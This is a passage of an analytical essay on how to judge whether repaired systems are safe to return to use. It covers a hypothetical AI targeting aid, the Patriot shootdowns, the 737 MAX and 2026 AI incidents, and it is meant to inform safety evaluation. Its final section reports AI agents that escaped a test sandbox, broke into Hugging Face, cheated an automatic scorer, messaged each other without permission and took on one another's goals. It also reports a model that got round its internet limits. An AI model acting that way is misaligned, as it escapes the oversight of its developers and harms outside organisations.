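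Extending a test after a bad result causes a milder version of the same problem. An unrepaired aid has a 5% chance of passing each of the two plans described earlier, 299 exposures with no failures or 473 with at most one. But if the crew plans for 299 and would extend the test to 473 after one failure, its total chance of accepting an unrepaired aid is about 7.6%. If it would also extend the test to 628 after a second failure, the chance rises to about 9.4%.

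Crews can't help looking at results as they come in, and with a weapon they should. Statisticians have methods that allow for this, called sequential tests. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with about a 5% chance of error either way, the crew could keep score like this:

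- add 1 point for each clean exposure
- subtract 254 points for each failure
- accept the repair if the score reaches 326
- send the aid back if the score falls to −326

An aid with no failures passes after 326 exposures. One failure raises the requirement to 580 clean exposures. If a second failure comes within about the first 180 exposures, the aid goes back to the developer at once. The crew can check the score after every exposure without raising the risk of error, because the rule already accounts for repeated checking.

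The test is designed to distinguish between two particular failure rates. An aid that fails 0.3% of the time might or might not pass, so a crew that would find 0.3% unacceptable would need to choose a different pair of rates and can expect a longer test.

### Easy conditions and missed failures

An aid may have a clean record because its cases were easy. Suppose half of the original 400 cases were difficult, with poor light or no visible emblem, and the unrepaired aid failed in 1.8% of those but only 0.2% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 1%. The unit then moves to open country in midsummer, where only 5% of cases are difficult. The unrepaired aid would now fail in just 0.28% of cases, and its chance of handling 300 cases without a failure would be 43%, compared with 5% at the original failure rate. If the operators count difficult and easy cases separately, they will see that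 the new record contains only about 15 difficult ones.

A failure that nobody notices also goes into the record as a clean exposure. If the crew misses half of the aid's failures, 300 apparently clean exposures leave a 21% chance that the fix did nothing, compared with 6% in the earlier calculation. As the crew comes to trust the aid, it may also check less carefully and catch fewer failures, which would improve the record even if the aid were no better.

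To estimate how many failures they are missing, operators could have people outside the crew review a random sample of recommendations, including ones nobody questioned. They could also slip recordings of known failures into the sample and see how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 known failures is probably missing some of the unidentified ones too.

### New versions and a changing enemy

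If a unit meets 50 protected vehicles a month, it needs six months to collect 299 exposures. If the developer updates the aid every month, no version will be in use long enough to reach that number. The operators could refuse updates for six months, but they might then miss a fix for another fault.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier clean record can carry over to a new version. They call it unconditional improvement, meaning that the new version is very probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. One way to achieve this is to add an independent safety monitor that can only prevent dangerous actions. Suppose the repaired aid has built up 1,000 clean exposures, and the developer adds a filter that can only block recommendations. Unless the developer installs the filter incorrectly, the new version can't pick an ambulance that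 the previous version would have left alone, so the 1,000 exposures still count. They would carry over less easily after retraining, which can make the aid better on some ambulances and worse on others. The filter may also block lawful targets, so it still needs a regression test.

An assessor may have only the weaker belief that systems built in the new way usually turn out no worse than systems built in the old way. A longer clean record for the old system can then lower confidence in the new one. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, clean experience with the old system raises confidence in the new one up to about 500 million uses, then lowers it. By that point the old system has proved so good that the assessor must take seriously the possibility that this particular replacement is worse. No targeting aid will have a record that long, but the example shows why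 a belief that the new method is generally an improvement is a poor reason to transfer the old system's record to the new one.

Conditions in the field can change even if the software stays the same. An enemy who notices that the aid now avoids vehicles with a red cross may start moving ammunition in them. Medics who have come under attack may paint over their emblems. A clean record from the spring would then be weak evidence of how the aid will perform in the autumn. The operators can give recent exposures more weight, but this effectively makes the sample smaller.

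Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another. Littlewood and colleagues recount that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in the Ariane 5, believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was destroyed within a minute of its launch in 1996. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for evidence from past operation. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, describes using such evidence to justify putting a component in a different environment as a problematic area.

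### How rare a failure a record can rule out

Confirming a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean exposures, which several crews could collect between them. Confirming much lower rates this way quickly becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

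Pooling records across crews helps with the targeting aid in the same way, provided that all the crews use the same version. Suppose 20 crews each meet 50 protected vehicles a month. They could collect 3,000 exposures in three months, but they would need 25 years to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Developers sometimes hope to avoid the wait by using a reliability growth model, which projects the trend in the times between past failures to predict how well a program will work after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-computer target, and finding the last one would have taken about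 340,000 years of testing.

Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that some large systems reach a stage where a fix is as likely to make the software less reliable as to improve it.

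Almost 20 years after making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still held. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For example, a developer could easily test a targeting aid on ten million computer-generated ambulances, but the crew would still have to ask how closely those ambulances resemble real ones.

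Even with these limits, a record can provide useful evidence about the aid, and it can easily confirm a fall from 1% to 0.1%. The limits matter more if the developer promises that the aid will never pick an ambulance again, because no crew could collect enough exposures to check that.

### Near misses as early signals

Researchers met the same difficulty with driverless cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that proving the cars reliable through test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

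In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Because crashes are more common, this would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to about 1 million. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would then need one year instead of 275. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags do much to keep crashes from becoming deaths, and driverless cars will still have them.

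For the targeting aid, a near miss is when it came close to recommending an attack on a protected vehicle but the crew never received the recommendation. The aid might have scored an ambulance just below its cut-off, or a filter might have stopped the recommendation. Suppose the old version had a near miss in 10% of exposures and the repaired version has had 2 in its first 100. An unrepaired aid would do that well only about once in 500 tries. This is much stronger evidence than 100 exposures without a failure, which left a 29% chance that the fix did nothing.

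However, fewer near misses may not mean fewer failures. Retraining might improve the scores of clearly marked ambulances, which produced most of the near misses, but not those of the muddy ones, which produced the failures. Before relying on near misses, the operators should check the old version's records to see whether near misses and failures happened in the same conditions. They should also be more willing to act on a rise in near misses than on a fall. If near misses increase, the crew can stop using the aid before it picks an ambulance, and a false alarm does comparatively little harm.

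Signals that depend on human behaviour are harder to interpret. Developers of driverless cars record disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that projecting the trend in disengagements is not a suitable basis for safety claims. One problem is that drivers may take over less often simply because they have come to trust the car. A crew could overrule its aid less often for the same reason.

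### The driverless-car record and combat

Driverless cars now have the kind of record that earlier researchers could only calculate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused an injury also fell significantly.

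*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a separate comparison based on insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Some of that advantage could have come from newer cars, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids.

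Deaths remain harder to assess. The same paper reports that Waymo's driverless mileage reached 200 million in February 2026. Even without a fatal crash, that would have fallen short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Driverless cars also change often, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note, so a record this long presumably covers many software versions. It is good evidence about the company's cars in general but less direct evidence about the version on the road today.

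A military unit would struggle to build a comparable record. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles on public roads, and a crash often leaves a damaged car, a police report or an insurance claim. Insurers have their own reasons to record the damage accurately. After an air strike, the evidence may lie in territory the unit can't enter, and whoever controls it may have reasons to misreport what happened. The unit that recommended the strike would also have to report its own mistake.

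Combat offers no good human benchmark either. Researchers can compare a driverless taxi with millions of human drivers in the same cities, correcting for road type and unreported crashes. Few armed forces could say how often crews without an aid mistake an ambulance for a target, so even a well-kept record would not show whether the aid does better than the people it assists.

Exposures are also fewer, and they come in bursts. A crew might see no ambulances for a month and then forty in a day, all near the same battle. Units can add to the total during exercises by driving their own ambulances past the cameras. They would know what each vehicle was, so they would miss fewer failures. But those vehicles would be cleaner and better marked than many in a war, and they would not be under fire. The exercise results should go into the re-evaluation, and the combat record should be counted separately.

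## Weapons and aircraft returned to use after serious failures

Armed forces and regulators have already had to decide whether to keep using machines after failures that killed people. The two best-documented cases in this section, the Patriot missile system and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, involved conventional automation, in which engineers write the rules, rather than machine learning. Two cases from 2026 involve newer AI tools, but much less is publicly known about them.

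Most of these failures were closer to performance errors than to ethical failures. The exception may be the strike on a school in Iran, because the law of war protects schoolchildren. But when failures are rare and deadly, proving that an ethical failure has been fixed is about as hard as proving that a performance error has.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado jet as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery.

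The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came, and they fired. The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), identified several contributing causes:

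- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could match them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew had no warning of it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
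- The crew's training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Another crew in the same position would therefore probably have fired too, so retraining this crew would probably not have been enough.

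By the end of April, a Patriot had also shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force to review Patriot's performance in the war. The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success but found that the encrypted version of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. It also found that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays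 and training, and it recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But the task force counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so with the two aircraft included, two of 11 targets were friendly. Neither figure shows how many chances this failure had to occur, which is the number of times a battery tracked a friendly aircraft that did not answer its query. The task force's public summary doesn't include that number.

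Even counting every flight, the army would have struggled to prove an improvement from its record in use. It would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown, one and a half times as many as in the 30 days of fighting, to show with 95% confidence (by the rule of three) that the rate had fallen below 2 in 41,000.

More is public about the changes the British intended than about what the Americans did. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004, the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the board's recommendations were being carried out (Caplin, 2004). One recommendation was for British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. The task force's full report is classified.

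To repeat the conditions in which the Tornado was lost, testers would need an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a battery with poor communications, and a crew that expected missiles and had about a minute to decide. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, from the Pentagon's test office, describes five flight tests for 2005, all against targets representing ballistic missiles. Patriot hit its targets in three tests and missed in two. These tests measured Patriot's ability to hit its intended targets and left open the question raised by the 2003 shootdowns, which was whether it would hold fire when a friendly aircraft approached.

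One of the misses came in a test meant to demonstrate software changes. The battery fired a third missile because of a false indication that a launch had failed, and all three missiles missed. The army was still looking for the cause.

More than two years after the shootdowns, the test office recommended testing Patriot during exercises with many types of aircraft. It also still wanted one or two more simulators that could present crews with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, to help verify fixes. Some test results are classified, so the army may have done further tests in secret.

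A later version of the software went through a longer trial with users, from May 2012 to a final regression test in January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The trial could show that crews now hold fire on silent friendly aircraft only if it included such aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor had activated flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down.

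MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2020), explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too high. If the sensor measuring that angle gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could counter this with a switch, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

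The first fix was a procedure for pilots. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same aircraft had met the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the fault with existing procedures, even without knowing about it beforehand, although only two crews had faced it by then and one had crashed. In November 2018, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, while the order was in force, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash.

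For the return to service, the FAA required that safety should no longer depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing rewrote MCAS in three main ways:

- It compares two sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- It stops while the pilots can still raise the nose with the control column alone.

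Boeing also fixed the warning that appears when the two sensors disagree. The warning was meant to be standard, but it had worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Operators had to test both sensors on each MAX before it carried passengers again.

The review went well beyond the fault that had caused the crashes. Simulator tests drew attention to a very unlikely failure in the flight-control computers that pilots would have had to respond to quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the resulting false commands. The FAA also re-examined the stabilizer's wiring and found some wires closer together than its rules allowed, although this played no part in either crash.

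Boeing produced most of the evidence. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator testing and did about 50 hours of its own. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the whole review, much of it checking rather than flying.

In one set of simulator tests, Boeing and the FAA had four airline crews respond to failures such as a sensor reading wrong by 40 degrees and a sensor breaking off during take-off. Boeing chose the seven scenarios, with the FAA's agreement, based on how difficult they were to detect and manage, and each crew faced at least four of them. Four crews are too few to estimate how often pilots would mishandle such failures. If one crew in five mishandled a failure, there would still be a 41% chance that all four crews tested handled it correctly.

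The case for the new MCAS rested less on such counts than on engineers' ability to read the rule about 5.5 degrees, work out what the software would do with any pair of readings, and confirm it with tests. Nobody can do this with a retrained image model, which has no written rule about ambulances. A separate filter on a targeting aid is easier to check this way, but only for the cases it covers.

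The FAA also tested and rejected a suggestion from some foreign regulators to let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The warning comes from the stick shaker, which shakes the control column and can be set off by a false sensor reading. Six FAA pilots tried pulling the breaker in simulators, in 42 test cases. Reaching it while properly strapped in badly distracted them from flying, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker also silenced the shaker but created new hazards that the pilots had difficulty recognising. The FAA decided that letting pilots pull the breaker was more dangerous than leaving the shaker on.

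After testing an early version of the MAX's repaired software, an FAA board concluded that pilots would need ground training but no simulator time, provided the design did not change further. Boeing then changed the software several times, so the board evaluated it again, and this time the FAA required every US airline pilot to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. A targeting crew could impose the same condition by having each approval of the targeting aid lapse when the developer changes the aid.

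The crashes had also weakened the case for letting Boeing judge its own work. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* cites a report that criticised the delegation of certification work to Boeing and concluded that schedule, cost and production pressures at the company had further compromised safety. The FAA kept all decisions about whether Boeing's redesign met the rules. According to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), it also kept the authority to certify each new MAX, which it would inspect individually and in person.

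The FAA also had outsiders check its judgement. It set up an advisory board of specialists who had not worked on the original approval, including experts from NASA and the US Air Force. The board raised 11 items for Boeing or the FAA to resolve before the aircraft returned. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the FAA in evaluating the procedures and training with airline crews. The European regulator, EASA, also carried out an extended design review, which it summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). However, all the regulators reviewed the same data from Boeing. They could disagree about what the data meant, but an error in it could have misled them all.

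The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it. American Airlines planned to resume some flights by late December. Each aircraft still needed its repairs and each pilot still needed the new training, so the MAX could return only gradually.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China with false intel*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard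 intelligence report and sent it out.

Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says that officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned operation. That check revealed the mistake and prevented the boarding.

These accounts all depend on CNN's anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another. They also differ about who made the mistake. Hindustan Times and TechRadar attribute it to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the analyst misidentified the cargo. Both could be true, since an analyst who passes on a chatbot's mistake has made one too. The difference affects the remedy, because a better chatbot would not help much if the analyst had misread a correct answer, and training analysts would not fix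 a faulty chatbot.

The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. A former official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, tools that other units use under different names might have the same weakness. The Pentagon and the command did not comment, and these accounts describe no fix, so outsiders have nothing to assess.

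If the analyst's unit saved the original material, it could first run the same version of the chatbot on that material many times to see how often the false conclusion comes back. It could then test a repaired version on records from other ships, including some that really had carried nuclear components, because a chatbot that never raised an alarm would pass the first test but be useless.

The way the report reached its readers also needs testing, because a standard format can make a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding. The command could run an exercise that mixes sound reports with deliberately false ones, and record how many of the false ones officers traced back to the source before acting. TechRadar notes that nobody has said publicly what checks the real report went through. Testing is more urgent because so many people use such tools: more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel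 used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months, though CNN's sources did not say whether the analyst was one of them.

### The school in Minab

Somewhat more is public about the strike on the school in Minab, which officials blame partly on an outdated entry in the targeting data. The role of Palantir's Maven software is still disputed, and the Pentagon does not plan to release its report until after the November elections. Such a delay is not unusual, since Britain published its summary on the Tornado 14 months after the shootdown.

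Two changes since the strike may be corrections. One is Maven's new function for rechecking the intelligence behind a target, though only an anonymous source has vouched for it publicly. The other is a new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, which includes more on reducing civilian harm. NDTV reports that it isn't clear whether the document reflects lessons from the war, and a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a process lasting several years. If most of that work came before the strike, the new text is weak evidence that anyone has corrected what went wrong in Minab.

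Investigators could give the new function a much harder test than the Minab file alone. They could collect several hundred old entries for sites that have since become schools, clinics or homes, mix them with entries that are still correct, and count how many of the outdated ones it flags. They should also count false alarms, because if the function flags half of all entries, planners in a hurry will learn to click past it. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, and investigators could use the same entries to check whether that catches anything Maven misses.

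Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The loss of the Tornado supports this warning, although it involved far older technology. A human crew made the final decision to fire, but they had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. A developer who offers a human check as the fix should therefore have to show how many errors people catch under the time pressure of real use.

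### What would have happened without the fix

Reports like these are good evidence of what investigators asked for and who judged the answers, but they can't show what would have happened without the repairs.

If an unrepaired fleet of 737 MAX aircraft crashed once every four months on average, roughly the gap between the two accidents, it would still have about a 37% chance of getting through its first four months back in service without a crash. The chance of having no crashes would fall to 5% after a year of flying at the earlier level, but the airlines planned to bring the aircraft back gradually. Pilots had also learned about MCAS by then and trained for its failure, so even the old software might have caused fewer crashes.

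The Patriot's later record has the same weakness. Once the 30 days of fighting ended, crews presumably had fewer friendly aircraft overhead and less reason to expect missiles. Crews who knew that Patriots had killed three allied airmen would also be slower to fire, regardless of the software's output. Any of these changes could explain a long period without another friendly-fire shootdown.

The cases with good reports are also unlikely to be typical. Foreign regulators could keep the MAX out of their countries, so Boeing had to satisfy several of them. The US Army operated the Patriot and ran its tests, although the Pentagon's test office commented on the results. Britain, which had lost two airmen to the Patriot, could ask what the Americans had changed but had no similar power to stop them from using it.

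Simulators can partly make up for the missing comparison, because testers can give the old and new software the same fault. FAA evaluators ran the original MCAS and an early repaired version in the same simulator, but they compared only how MCAS operated normally and what happened when it shut down. A more useful test for the crashes would feed both versions the false sensor reading and check whether only the old one keeps pushing the nose down. The army could run a similar test with a recording of the Tornado's descent. The crews would have to not know what the blip on the screen was, and the test would need to include enough real missiles that crews could not pass by always holding fire.

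## AI agents paused and restarted in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers had to decide whether to keep running agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI paused and restarted parts of its work several times between July and October. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

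In these cases OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. It ran its own agents on its own computers, so it could fix them and put them back into use without approval from a crew or customer.

### A restart that lasted one day

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened after OpenAI had found a problem, fixed it and restarted the tests.

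According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that an internal software service had been taken over, and traced this to agents. They fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents exploited a different flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt service.

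The repair seems to have fixed the flaw it targeted. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. This was weak evidence for launching tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI was about to do, because three failures in a row would happen one time in eight even if half of all attempts succeeded.

OpenAI had repaired the service without understanding why the agents were attacking it. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not realise how important this was. A developer would make a similar repair if it disabled a targeting aid only on the road where the aid had selected an ambulance as a target.

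### The causes OpenAI gave

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, continuing with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and taking on one another's goals. OpenAI also blames itself for running the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, and for responding poorly to early warnings.

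There is good evidence that impossible tasks played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The evidence about training is weaker. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training rewarded some of these attempts. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the agents' behavior. It could test this explanation by retraining a copy of the model without those rewards and checking whether the probing becomes rarer. It could also give agents the unsolved tasks with explicit permission to stop.

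OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, puts more weight on the automatic scorer. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. This is partly a difference of emphasis, because OpenAI discusses the scorer too, but it affects the repair. Hiding the answers won't stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

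### The conditions for restarting

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped work with its most capable models on research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

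The break-in was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The new requirements therefore had to deal with stronger models as well as with the old failure. The main ones were:

- stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model
- networks in which a single break-in does not open a way to the internet
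- monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July
- a pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false
- more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended

Staff can check fairly easily whether monitoring is switched on. OpenAI's August posts do not give a threshold for evidence of alignment, so it is much harder for staff to check whether they have enough. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who may approve a restart.

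OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI had sensible reasons not to wait until it was certain. It used smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, which it could hardly have learned with everything switched off. It also moved safety research to the new environments first. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Paying this much probably means OpenAI is taking the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the monitoring works.

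### What OpenAI retested

OpenAI quarantined the internal model that had caused most of the damage in July. The company therefore had to show only that other models would be safe under the new controls, not that it had repaired this one.

OpenAI's clearest retest involved a different system. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during an internal trial, misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that could interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, and it restored only limited access to the model.

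This procedure was sound because the earlier failures gave OpenAI a baseline for the new results. OpenAI also says that doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, which no replay could show by itself. But it published this on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so a good retest of one model had not prevented harm from others.

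OpenAI ran its monitors on records of what the agents did in the July incident. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI tested them on the same cases it had used to build them. Replaying records also can't show how staff would have responded to an alert. They might have stopped everything or let the test continue, as they did in June.

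OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it had for customers in July would have prevented the incident. In one set of experiments, a model became more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI added both at once, so the experiments do not show which of them helped, and it describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report.

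The most direct comparison used the hardest tasks from the original test, along with nearby systems that a model might try to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks honestly, so it had not simply stopped working.

*Path to Astra* does not give the number of runs, but even a small test would be convincing evidence that the two models differ. With 20 runs each, 11 attempts by one model and none by the other would happen less than once in 10,000 tries if both were equally likely to attack. The result is weaker evidence of Astra's actual attack rate, which could still be as high as 6% after 50 runs without an attempt. Astra may also have recognised the test. Because Astra and Sol are different models, Astra's better behaviour is not evidence that anyone repaired Sol or the quarantined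 model.

### What outsiders checked

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

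The investigation was a serious check on what the agents had done, but it did not check the repair because OpenAI's planned changes were outside its scope. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and suggested changes. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the repairs.

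METR has since called for broader outside investigations. According to The Decoder, these would assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root causes, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks. A developer that wanted the findings before deciding whether to restart its models might therefore have to keep them off longer than planned.

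### The September incident

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, 23 days after restarting the large run.

The July agents had exploited unknown weaknesses in software, whereas the September model used a configuration error, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The behaviour was similar, however. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on OpenAI's incident report, describes a model that could not complete its task with the tools it had and looked for a way out. The July agents had also looked for ways around their restrictions when they couldn't solve their tasks. An operator would call this a related failure, like that of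 an aid that no longer picks ambulances with muddy emblems but picks one on a thermal camera.

So the August repair had not removed the behaviour from every model. It may still have made incidents rarer or less harmful. Suppose OpenAI had thought on 28 August that there was an 80% chance the repair had worked. Suppose also that an unrepaired system would have a 60% chance of such an incident over the next three weeks, and a repaired one a 10% chance. Once the incident has happened, the chance that the repair worked is

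(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

or 40%. That is a large fall, but it is far from proof that the repair failed.

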